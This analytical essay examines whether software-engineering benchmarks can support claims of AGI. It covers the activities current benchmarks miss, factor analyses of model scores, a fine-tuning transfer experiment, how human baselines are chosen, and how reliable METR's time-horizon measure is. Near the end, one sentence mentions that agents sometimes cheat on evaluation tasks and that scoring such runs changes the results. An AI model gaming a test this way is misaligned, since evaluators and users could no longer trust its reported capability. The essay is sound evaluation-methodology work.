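**The case against.** Code is unusually easy to check. A developer can have a model attempt a programming task thousands of times, run the tests automatically and reward the attempts that pass. Formal mathematics has the same advantage, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis first came to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and that the company then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Such a reduction is feasible because a computer can confirm after each change that the proof still holds. A business plan can't be checked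 this way, and its author may wait a year to find out whether it was any good.

A system could therefore reach human level in software engineering because it has general ability, or because its developer trained it intensively where feedback is easy to get. How strongly the achievement supports a claim of AGI depends on how often systems without general ability would also reach human level. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of systems with general ability would do so. The achievement would then multiply the odds that a system has general ability by only 1.9 if half of the systems without it would also reach human level, and by 19 if 5 percent would. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about what share of systems without general ability would reach human level, which nobody has measured.

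The available evidence suggests that the abilities of current systems are quite uneven. Artificial Analysis found that Astra used about 70 percent fewer tokens than its predecessor on software engineering benchmarks but did worse on tests of customer support and of reasoning over long documents. According to Huxiu, an AI running a small shop in San Francisco by itself fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without scrutiny, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. Mollick's trials suggest that performance can also be uneven within a single task. Fable 5.2 wrote a research paper on company registration fees that he rated above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also failed to preregister the study, although he had asked it to.

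The argument from automation is easier to test than the argument from shared abilities. A tester can give a coding agent an office's payroll or a clinic's appointment book, let it build whatever software it needs, and score the payslips or appointments against the work of the people who normally do the job. If the agent does well across many such jobs, the results are direct evidence that it meets a work-based definition of AGI, and testers don't have to infer this from its coding score.

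## Defining software engineering and choosing tasks that cover it

A benchmark meant to cover all of software engineering has to start with a description of the job from which tasks can be sampled. Its designer has to divide the work into activities, decide which other differences between tasks matter, and choose tasks in stated proportions.

Researchers who study human programmers often skip this step too. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023), in *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, examined 83 articles about experiments with people, from five leading software engineering journals. The threats to construct validity discussed in these articles were mostly that the *indicators*, the things researchers measure, were too narrow, and seldom involved the definition of the concept itself. In one exception, a tool detected a "code smell", a sign of poor structure, in code that developers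 considered fine. Running the tool on more code wouldn't have helped, because its definition of the smell differed from the developers'.

### What software engineers do

A benchmark designer can start from the *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (SWEBOK), the IEEE Computer Society's summary of the generally accepted knowledge in the field. The society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics* lists 18 knowledge areas. According to IEEE's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)*, architecture and operations are among the areas new to this version, so a designer who worked from the previous edition could easily have left out operations.

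Most of the practical content fits under seven activities:

- **Requirements:** finding out what users and other stakeholders need, resolving conflicts between them, and cutting what the project can't afford.
- **Design:** dividing a system into components, deciding how they interact, and recording the reasons.
- **Implementation:** writing code, reusing existing code, handling errors and tuning performance.
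- **Testing:** choosing test cases, working out what the correct result would be, and deciding when to stop.
- **Review:** finding faults in other people's requirements, designs and code.
- **Maintenance:** understanding existing code, predicting what a change will affect, and then correcting or adapting the code.
- **Operation:** releasing software, monitoring it, dealing with incidents and restoring an earlier version when a release fails.

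The other areas don't all need their own tasks. Security, for example, can be part of any of the seven activities, while mathematics is background knowledge that engineers use while doing other work. SWEBOK also describes what engineers should know, and an agent could know all of it without being able to do the job. It might explain every technique for prioritizing requirements and still be unable to talk a client out of an expensive feature.

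Berndt and colleagues suggest that ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, may help designers identify what else a benchmark should cover. The standard concerns qualities of the finished product, such as reliability, security and maintainability, so it complements a list of activities. Adding a payment page, for example, is an implementation task, but the page can work correctly and still be insecure or hard to change. A designer who uses both lists can find activities missing from the tasks and qualities missing from the scoring.

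### Other differences between tasks

Tasks within one activity can still differ greatly. A web shop, a phone app and pacemaker firmware require different knowledge and tolerate different kinds of failure. Programming language and codebase size also matter. Berndt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents resolved fewer issues in larger repositories, did worse on more complex fixes, and set up test environments more successfully in some languages than in others.

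Tasks also differ in how fully they are specified. At one extreme, a published standard defines the correct behavior down to the error messages. A typical bug report leaves more open. At the other extreme, a manager says only that customers find the checkout confusing. An agent that does well with complete specifications may do badly when it has to work out what to build, so a benchmark that uses only complete specifications can't support a claim about less fully specified tasks.

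Seven activities, six kinds of software, five languages, three codebase sizes and three degrees of specification give 7 × 6 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,890 combinations, and no designer will write good tasks for all of them. It is more realistic to include every *pair* of values at least once, such as review with phone apps, or maintenance with large codebases. This takes at least 42 tasks, because there are 7 × 6 pairs of an activity and a kind of software, and each needs its own task. A set that small could cover every pair, but it wouldn't measure performance on any activity precisely. For a success rate near 50 percent, a margin of error of about 10 percentage points requires roughly 100 independent tasks, so measuring all seven activities that precisely would take about 700.

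The designer must also decide how much each activity counts. The IEEE Computer Society publishes one set of weights in the specification for its Level 1 exam, which assigns 12 percent of the questions to construction (SWEBOK's term for implementation), 10 percent to design, 9 percent to testing, 8 percent to requirements, 6 percent to maintenance and 4 percent to operations. The rest cover subjects such as security, economics and computing foundations. Architecture gets no questions, although it has its own chapter in SWEBOK, which shows how far the weights depend on the purpose of a test. The exam tests knowledge, so its weights don't indicate how engineers spend their time.

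Weights based on working time would measure something different, and they can give a noticeably different score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 percent of implementation tasks, 80 percent of testing, 70 percent of maintenance, 60 percent of operations, 50 percent of design and 40 percent of requirements tasks. With the exam's weights for these six activities, its overall score is 67 percent. Now suppose a company's time records show half of all hours going to implementation, 15 percent each to testing and maintenance, 10 percent to design, and 5 percent each to requirements and operations. With those weights, the same agent scores 77.5 percent.

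Weighting by hours also has a weakness, since an hour spent on the wrong requirement can waste a month of programming. Publishing the six separate results alongside any total lets readers apply their own weights and keeps the 40 percent for requirements visible.

### What current benchmarks cover

Berndt and colleagues used the papers that introduced the nine benchmarks in the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to identify the construct each benchmark was meant to measure. One of them read the papers and recorded the constructs, with some analysis by a language model. The table marks a construct as "inferred" if the paper didn't state it. Several benchmarks use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for judging a solution.

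| Benchmark | Tasks | Construct | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 new tasks in 91 open-source projects and five languages | Software engineering | Pass rate |
| FrontierCode | 150 tasks by maintainers of 36 open-source projects | Coding (inferred) | Pass rate; weighted rubric score |
| FrontierSWE | 34 tasks in five categories, including performance optimization and AI research | Not analysed | Not analysed |
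| SWE-Atlas | 124 questions about code, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks | Software engineering (inferred) | Pass rate; share of rubric sets passed |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 issues from 42 projects in nine languages | Software engineering | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 tasks with visual content from 17 JavaScript libraries | Bug fixing (inferred) | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 18 of them proprietary | Software development (inferred) | Pass rate |
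| Terminal-Bench | 66 command-line tasks | Command-line use (inferred) | Pass rate |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 written specifications for web applications | Web development (inferred) | Share of browser workflows that succeed |

The inferred labels affect how serious the gaps look. The label for SWE-bench Pro rests on its developers' statement that it captures "the complexity and diversity of real-world software development". Another reader might have labeled the same tasks "issue resolution", a construct that the tasks cover much better. Berndt and colleagues say that the inferred labels are their interpretation and don't show that the benchmarks' developers defined such a construct.

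Berndt and colleagues did not sort the benchmarks by activity, so the entries in the next table are judgements based on their descriptions. "Yes" means the score depends directly on how well the agent performs the activity, and "part" means the tasks or the scoring include only some of it.

| Benchmark | Requirements | Design | Implementation | Testing | Review | Maintenance | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
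| DeepSWE | no | no | yes | no | no | part | no |
| FrontierCode | no | no | yes | part | no | part | no |
| FrontierSWE | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| SWE-Atlas | part | part | part | yes | no | yes | no |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | no | no | yes | no | no | part | no |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | no | no | yes | no | no | part | no |
| SWE-bench Pro | no | no | yes | no | no | part | no |
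| Terminal-Bench | no | no | part | no | no | no | part |
| Vibe Code Bench | no | part | yes | no | no | no | no |

Some of the "part" entries are generous. Fixing a reported bug is one kind of maintenance, but an agent that fixes it in a fresh snapshot never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier changes. SWE-Atlas includes underspecified tasks, so the agent has to interpret what someone wants, but this is different from eliciting requirements from people who disagree. In Vibe Code Bench the agent decides how to structure a whole application, but the score depends on what happens in the browser, so a badly structured application can score as well as a well-structured one. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gives building a Linux kernel from source and configuring a git server to publish to a web server as examples from an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Both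 are operations work, but short tasks like these don't include keeping a service running for months or handling a failure at night.

Review is not covered at all. Adding SWE-bench Pro to a report that already has SWE-bench Multilingual brings in more projects and some proprietary code, but no new activity. The company reports also cover less than the table suggests. OpenAI's report on Astra uses only the question-answering part of SWE-Atlas, and the reports on Opus 5.5 and Argon don't use SWE-Atlas at all, so none of the three includes its test-writing or refactoring tasks. Their only coverage of testing comes from FrontierCode, whose rubric has items on the quality of tests.

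Sjøberg and Bergersen name two related weaknesses. *Mono-operation* is the use of a single indicator for a concept, and *mono-method* is the use of a single way of collecting data. A benchmark that reports only a pass rate, and determines it only by running tests, has both. Rubrics reduce the second weakness, although a language model often applies them and someone then has to check its judgements. Better record-keeping would also help readers see what a score covers. Berndt and colleagues examined the task data of seven benchmarks. Six give the repository name, four give each task's programming language, and two give some measure of difficulty. If a benchmark doesn't give the language of each task, a reader can't tell whether a good average hides a poor result in one language.

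### A broad name and 22 tasks

*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers much less than its name suggests. Its 22 tasks require agents to build software from written standards in MoonBit, a new programming language. Each task comes with the standard, a fixed set of function signatures and a tenth of the tests. The agent writes the missing code and may keep submitting it until the hidden tests pass. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each task needs 1,000 to 10,000 lines of core code and would take an experienced developer weeks or months.

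The design's strengths include tasks much longer than those in SWE-bench and the use of MoonBit, a language with so little existing code that an agent can't easily recall a finished solution. In the first published results, from February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22 tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15. Zhang and colleagues also observed that as the agents' codebases grew, reading code became more of a bottleneck than writing it, which is a good reason to test code comprehension separately.

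Still, 21 of the 22 tasks involve reading input in a defined format or language, such as CSV, HTML, Python or ZIP. The other is a solver for logical formulas. No task involves user interfaces, databases or repairing old systems. The agent designs the internal structure, but the public interface is fixed and the standard defines what the software must do. The score does not account for speed or memory use. A high score therefore supports the claim that an agent can build parsers and similar components from a complete specification, which is far narrower than the "SWE" in the benchmark's name, let alone the "AGI".

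### When one score can stand for many skills

Narrow coverage would matter less if one underlying ability determined how well an agent did at requirements, design and all the other activities, because any reasonable sample of tasks would then measure that ability. Psychometricians call this kind of ability a *reflective* construct, since the scores reflect a common cause.

The alternative is a bundle of separate skills, which psychometricians call a *formative* construct. A decathlon total is an example. The ten events define it, so dropping the pole vault would change what the total means, even if most good decathletes are also good vaulters.

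Evidence from people gives some support to the idea of one programming skill. Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå had 65 professional developers from eight countries solve 19 Java tasks over two days, and fitted a Rasch model to the results. In its simplest form, the model gives the probability that a person with skill θ solves a task of difficulty *b*:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When skill equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent when skill is one unit higher and to 88 percent at two units. The model gives each person one skill score and each task one difficulty score, so it fits badly if half of the developers find databases easy and graphics hard while the other half find the reverse. Bergersen and colleagues found the fit satisfactory, and the resulting scores correlated with outside measures as theory predicted. This supports a single scale for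 Java programming among professionals. The study included no tasks in other languages and no AI systems, and evidence for a single programming scale doesn't show whether requirements work belongs on it.

Factor analysis addresses the same question for several tests at once. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes it as a way to separate the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. With one factor *g*, a model's standardized score on test *i* is

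x_i = λ_i g + e_i

where the *loading* λ_i measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and e_i is everything else. If the e terms are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose tests of implementation, testing and maintenance have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their correlations should then be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If design and requirements correlate at 0.9 with each other but only at 0.3 with the other three, one factor can't reproduce the pattern, and the analyst needs a second.

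Among people, scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively. According to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, the largest factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance. Language models often show an even stronger pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Every loading was above 0.76. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explained about 58 percent of the variance in the test with the lowest loading. The other 42 percent or so is large enough to include real differences in skill as well as noise.

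The number of factors also depends on which tests the analyst includes. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), while another found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that don't cover all the relevant abilities. The analysis can't find a factor for work that none of the tests includes, so running it on the benchmarks above would provide no information about code review.

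### Seven models tuned for SWE-bench

In their Django experiment, Shibaev and colleagues test for a shared ability more directly by checking whether models trained to resolve issues also get better at writing, completing and repairing methods.

To build the tasks, they replaced the body of each method in Django 4.0.4 with a stub that returns nothing, and ran the project's tests. They kept only those methods whose removal made at least one test fail, since they couldn't otherwise check an answer. The final test set had 359 methods. As a more distant comparison, they added 341 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles.

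Shibaev and colleagues compared each of the seven models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, with its base model. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing a method | Completing a method | Repairing a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
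| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model improved by 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. On the four other tests, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons and rose in ten. No model improved on all four, and only DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark) had more gains than declines.

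The important finding is that the extra training produced large gains on one benchmark and no consistent gain elsewhere. The 18 declines in 28 comparisons don't show that it made models worse at coding in general. If each comparison were a coin toss, 18 or more declines would occur about 9 percent of the time, and these comparisons aren't independent, because each model appears four times. Many of the changes are also small. A score near 60 percent on 359 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and Shibaev and colleagues ran each model only once per task. They interpret the overall pattern as no change in ability on other tasks, with some models getting worse.

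Some of the declines have little to do with programming. Across the three Django tasks, the success rate fell from 52.4 to 43.1 percent, and about 47 percent of the newly failed answers had broken indentation or a format that the scoring program couldn't read. The small SWE-agent-LM-7B, for example, wrapped its code in tags meant for an agent's tools. The rest of the new failures were substantive mistakes.

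These models were trained to work inside a harness, which the experiment removed, so Shibaev and colleagues also tested method writing with one. Inside an agent harness with a limit of ten steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B succeeded on 39.6 percent of the tasks and its base model on 8.6 percent, so the training had clearly taught it something useful. Yet the base model succeeded on 64.1 percent when given the file directly without a harness, and the trained model needed up to 75 steps in the harness to reach 63.5 percent. Much of what the trained model had learned seems to have been how to operate the harness. That skill matters to anyone who buys an agent, but it is different from writing better code, and a SWE-bench score combines the two.

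Shibaev and colleagues then trained two base models on each of the Django tasks separately. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on. On the tasks they weren't trained on, scores fell in 13 cases and rose in five. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on repair went from 17.8 to 41.0 percent on repair and from 15.2 to 15.0 percent on LiveCodeBench.

### Correlated scores and what they leave open

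One could argue, however, that a good coding benchmark already measures most of what a broader one would, because leading models' scores on different kinds of benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, nearly as high as the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests.

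The range of models explains part of this agreement. Epoch AI points out that general ability rises with release date and computing power, so models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Its data for one benchmark include models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

Two unrelated skills can correlate strongly across models just because developers improve both every year. Suppose release date contributes a variance of 4 to each skill, and everything else contributes a variance of 1 that is independent between the two. The correlation across all models is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, but among models released in the same month it is zero. Height and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren for a similar reason, since both increase with age, but measuring height can't replace a vocabulary test.

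Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one dimension accounts for about half of the variance in its benchmark data, and describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay for work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The post finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out because they are good at agentic tasks but comparatively poor at vision and mathematics.

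The contingent explanation would reconcile the correlations with the Django experiment. A large company trains a new model on many kinds of work at once, so its scores rise together. The teams behind the seven small models trained them for one kind of work, and only that score rose clearly. But the experiment can't show that the largest models work this way, since a bigger model may transfer more from one task to another. Shibaev and colleagues also ran several commercial models on their Django tasks, mainly to confirm that the tasks were solvable. GPT-5 repaired 79.7 percent of the broken methods, compared with 61.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly better at writing methods, scoring 86.4 percent to GPT-5's 84.7.

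Even a high correlation leaves room for large errors about a particular model. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports that among ten models, Kimi K2 ranked fourth on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench. A company that chose it for command-line work because of its SWE-bench score would have picked one of the weaker models for that work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes a method for placing models on a single scale, acknowledges that one number can't fully describe what a model can do.

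The correlations also cover only work that already has a benchmark. If no benchmark scores an agent's ability to elicit requirements or review a colleague's design, nobody can compute how strongly those abilities correlate with its pass rate on bug fixes. Berndt and colleagues plan to study the factor structure of agents' coding abilities, and they will face this limit unless they add tasks that test these skills.

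A designer who wants to leave out an activity, such as code review, can first run a small test of whether scores on the remaining tasks predict scores on it. The designer would write perhaps 100 review tasks and give them to models with similar release dates and a reasonable spread of implementation scores. If the review scores closely tracked the implementation scores, and still did after some of the models received training on implementation alone, a benchmark without review tasks could safely rank models on both activities.

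Even a perfect correlation between models' scores on a benchmark and their skill at review wouldn't show whether they review code as well as people do, because it would only show that the models rank in the same order on both. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for three models on both SWE-Bench Pro's hard set and the code questions of SWE-Atlas. Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Beam rank in that order on both, so the rank correlation is perfect, but they score 88.2, 84.3 and 76.5 percent on SWE-Bench Pro and 68.0, 61.0 and 31.8 percent on the code questions. The questions may be harder for people as well as models, or the models may be further from human level at understanding code than at changing it. To tell which, a tester needs to know how people do on the same tasks.

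## Choosing the human comparison

A tester measuring human performance on a set of tasks has to decide which people to test and under what conditions. Majumdar points out that people differ in education, experience and access to tools. Two reasonable comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent.

### Which people, and which statistic

Suppose eleven professional engineers each attempt the same 100 tasks and solve 12, 20, 41, 55, 62, 66, 68, 71, 74, 83 and 91 of them. The two lowest scorers gave up early. The five junior engineers solved 12, 41, 55, 62 and 68. An agent solves 64.

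| Standard | Tasks solved | Agent, with 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the five junior engineers | 55 | Above |
| Mean of all eleven | 58.5 | Above |
| Median of all eleven | 66 | Below |
| Mean of the nine who didn't give up | 67.9 | Below |
| Median of the six senior engineers | 72.5 | Below |
| 90th percentile of all eleven | 83 | Below |

The developer could truthfully say that the agent beats the average professional, even though most of the professionals beat the agent. The mean is lower than the median because the two engineers who gave up pull it down. If the tester leaves them out, the agent falls below the mean as well. A claim about the 90th percentile would be the least secure, since with eleven participants it depends on one person's score.

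Specialization complicates the comparison further. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of database, graphics and security tasks, and three specialists each solve 90 percent of the tasks in their own field and 40 percent in the other two. Each scores about 57 percent overall. An agent that solves 70 percent in every field has a higher overall score than any of them but does worse than the specialist in each field. A small firm that can afford only one engineer might reasonably call that agent better than human, while a firm that employs all three specialists would not.

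Teams are harder to beat than individuals. Three engineers who each solve 66 percent of the tasks still solve only 66 percent as a team if they all fail on the same tasks, but about 96 percent if their failures are independent (1 − 0.34³). This assumes the team can tell which of its solutions is right. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that makes several attempts and submits the best one, so the fair comparison for an agent with three attempts is a person with three attempts or a team of three.

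For work on an existing project, the most demanding comparison is often with the project's own maintainers. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) show how much this choice can matter. They took five recent issues from a codebase at METR, the AI-testing non-profit where most of them work. The maintainers fixed the issues as part of their normal work. Contractors who were skilled engineers but new to the code then tried to fix them too.

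| Piece of work | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 |

Kwa and colleagues summarize the difference as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The contractor's fix for issue 8 needed changes before the maintainers would merge it, and the contractor on issue 9 worked on a slightly different version. Four comparisons from one codebase can't establish a general ratio, but they show that professionals can take very different amounts of time on the same task. Three language models attempted the same issues, and their success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. For example, the models never completed issue 11 in about 30 runs, although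 it only required simple comments in ten Python files.

Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so a tester who uses them as the standard has to measure their disagreement too. In a METR study, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects judged patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted only 68 percent of the 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divides an agent's acceptance rate by 68 percent, which turns a rate of 34 percent into an adjusted score of 50. With only 47 patches, the 95 percent interval for the human rate runs from about 55 to 81 percent, so the adjusted score could range from about 42 to 62.

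### Conditions that have to match

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, describes how developers should report a human baseline, and its advice applies equally well to software. Developers should disclose the number of participants, their qualifications, the recruitment method, the resources participants could use, the results, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If they summarize the human and model results with different statistics, they should explain why. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

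Time is the most obvious condition to match. If engineers solve 40 percent of the tasks in an hour and 65 percent in a day, an agent that solves 50 percent does better than engineers given an hour and worse than engineers given a day. A tester could give both sides the same number of hours or, because agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete, the same budget. Kwa and colleagues calculated that more than 80 percent of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would earn for the same task, at about $144 an hour. With equal budgets, the agent could make many more attempts.

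METR generally gives people and agents the same instructions and computing environment, but its rules on AI tools have varied. For most of its longer tasks, which come from a collection called HCAST, it discarded attempts by contractors who used AI tools against the rules. For RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning problems, participants could use them. A comparison with unaided engineers indicates whether an agent matches human skill, while a comparison with AI-assisted engineers is more relevant to a company whose staff already use such tools. The assisted baseline will also rise as the tools improve, so testers who use one need to report which tools people had and when. Testers need to report internet access in the same way, because looking up an answer is a normal part of engineering but may also lead straight to a published solution.

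**Familiarity.** The maintainers in the METR experiment knew the code, unlike the contractors. The test can also be unfamiliar. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An agent with a well-made harness may have less trouble with these steps, which would give it an advantage that has little to do with engineering.

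**Revision after feedback.** A developer who submits a patch to an open-source project usually gets comments and revises the patch in response. The agents in METR's code-review study got one attempt and no comments, and METR warns that the study therefore does not compare AI with people on equal terms. A tester can fix the mismatch by sending the reviewers' comments back to the agent, or by judging people on their first submissions too.

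METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. This was a sensible way to collect completion times, but it also gave people a reason to guess or to abandon a hard task for one where they could earn more. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. That 51 percent success rate underestimates what the same people could do if they had a reason to persist.

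Agents also give up on tasks. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and classified half of them as premature abandonment, in which the model stopped midway or submitted an answer without checking it. A tester who counts quitting as a failure for agents but excuses it in people must justify the difference. Boredom or an interruption could plausibly justify excusing a person who quits, but lack of skill does not.

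### How METR's time horizon works

Most human comparisons put an agent's score next to people's scores on the same tasks. METR's *time horizon* instead uses people to measure how long each task is. The original suite had 170 tasks that ranged from one second to 30 hours of human work. One of the shortest was to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task was to write custom graphics-chip code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

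The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people do each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so times of two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the agent has to reach a threshold based on human performance.
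3. An analyst fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, which gives the probability of success for each task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80 percent is its 80 percent horizon.

The curve has the same form as the Rasch model of programming skill, with the logarithm of the horizon *h* in place of a person's skill and the logarithm of the task length *t* in place of difficulty:

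P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

The slope β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The Rasch model estimates a task's difficulty from the results, while METR fixes it in advance from human working time, so the answer is in minutes and hours instead of abstract units. The fit also gives similar tasks less weight. Each task in a family of *n* counts for 1/√n, so ten variants of a crossword task count for about three tasks.

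On the original suite, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times as long as the second, a difference of about 3.42 doublings (log₂ 10.7). The odds of success are even at the 50 percent horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80 percent horizon, so the log-odds differ by ln 4, or 1.386. The slope is therefore 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling, which means that the model's odds of success fell by about a third each time the task length doubled.

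| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

These are points on a fitted curve, not success rates measured at each task length. They are also very uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for the 50 percent horizon ran from 110 minutes to more than 21 hours.

### The latest figures

METR (2026) replaced the earlier Opus 4.5 figures in January 2026, when it introduced a second version of the suite, *Time Horizon 1.1*, with 228 tasks, and moved its tests to different software. Opus 4.5's time horizon rose to 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. Since the models were the same, a horizon depends on the set of tasks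 as well as the agent.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. The January values for recent models are therefore somewhat too high. How runs are scored when an agent cheats can also change a horizon.

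On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis from October, describes Mythos as the last point in the series, so the chart gives no horizon for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The suite doesn't have enough hard tasks to measure them reliably.

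### How reliable the human times are

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, where the strongest models' time horizons fall. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and uses estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated the lengths of 29 percent of tasks across the whole suite. Much of the shortage is due to the time needed to collect measurements. Timing four people on each of the 31 longest tasks would take at least 992 hours, even if every attempt succeeded, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts in the original study.

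Estimates of how long a task takes people can be far off. Kwa and colleagues checked some of the estimates in SWE-bench Verified, which annotators had made for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues estimated at less than 15 minutes, and between two and three hours on each of two issues estimated at one to four hours. The estimates were too low for three of the four short tasks, where learning the code made up most of the work. Six tasks are too few to show how well experts estimate a 20-hour task.

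Measured times are also biased, because METR averages only the successful attempts. Suppose five people attempt a task. Two finish, in two and three hours, and the other three give up but would have needed 12 hours each. METR would take the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is 2.4 hours, whereas the geometric mean of all five is 6.4 hours. An agent that succeeds therefore gets credit for only 2.4 hours of work. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably understates the length of long tasks and therefore underestimates the models.

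Using contractors has the opposite effect. If METR had timed people who already knew the code, many tasks would have taken less time, and the horizons would have been shorter. Dividing 289 minutes by the ratios of 5 and 18 gives 58 and 16 minutes, which suggests how much the horizon might depend on the comparison group. This is only an illustration, because the ratios come from ordinary issues that required background knowledge, while METR designed most of its tasks to need little. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project.

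Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the relationship between the two, instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Difficulty for agents rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line did, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models, so this problem barely changes the figures for Opus 4.5.

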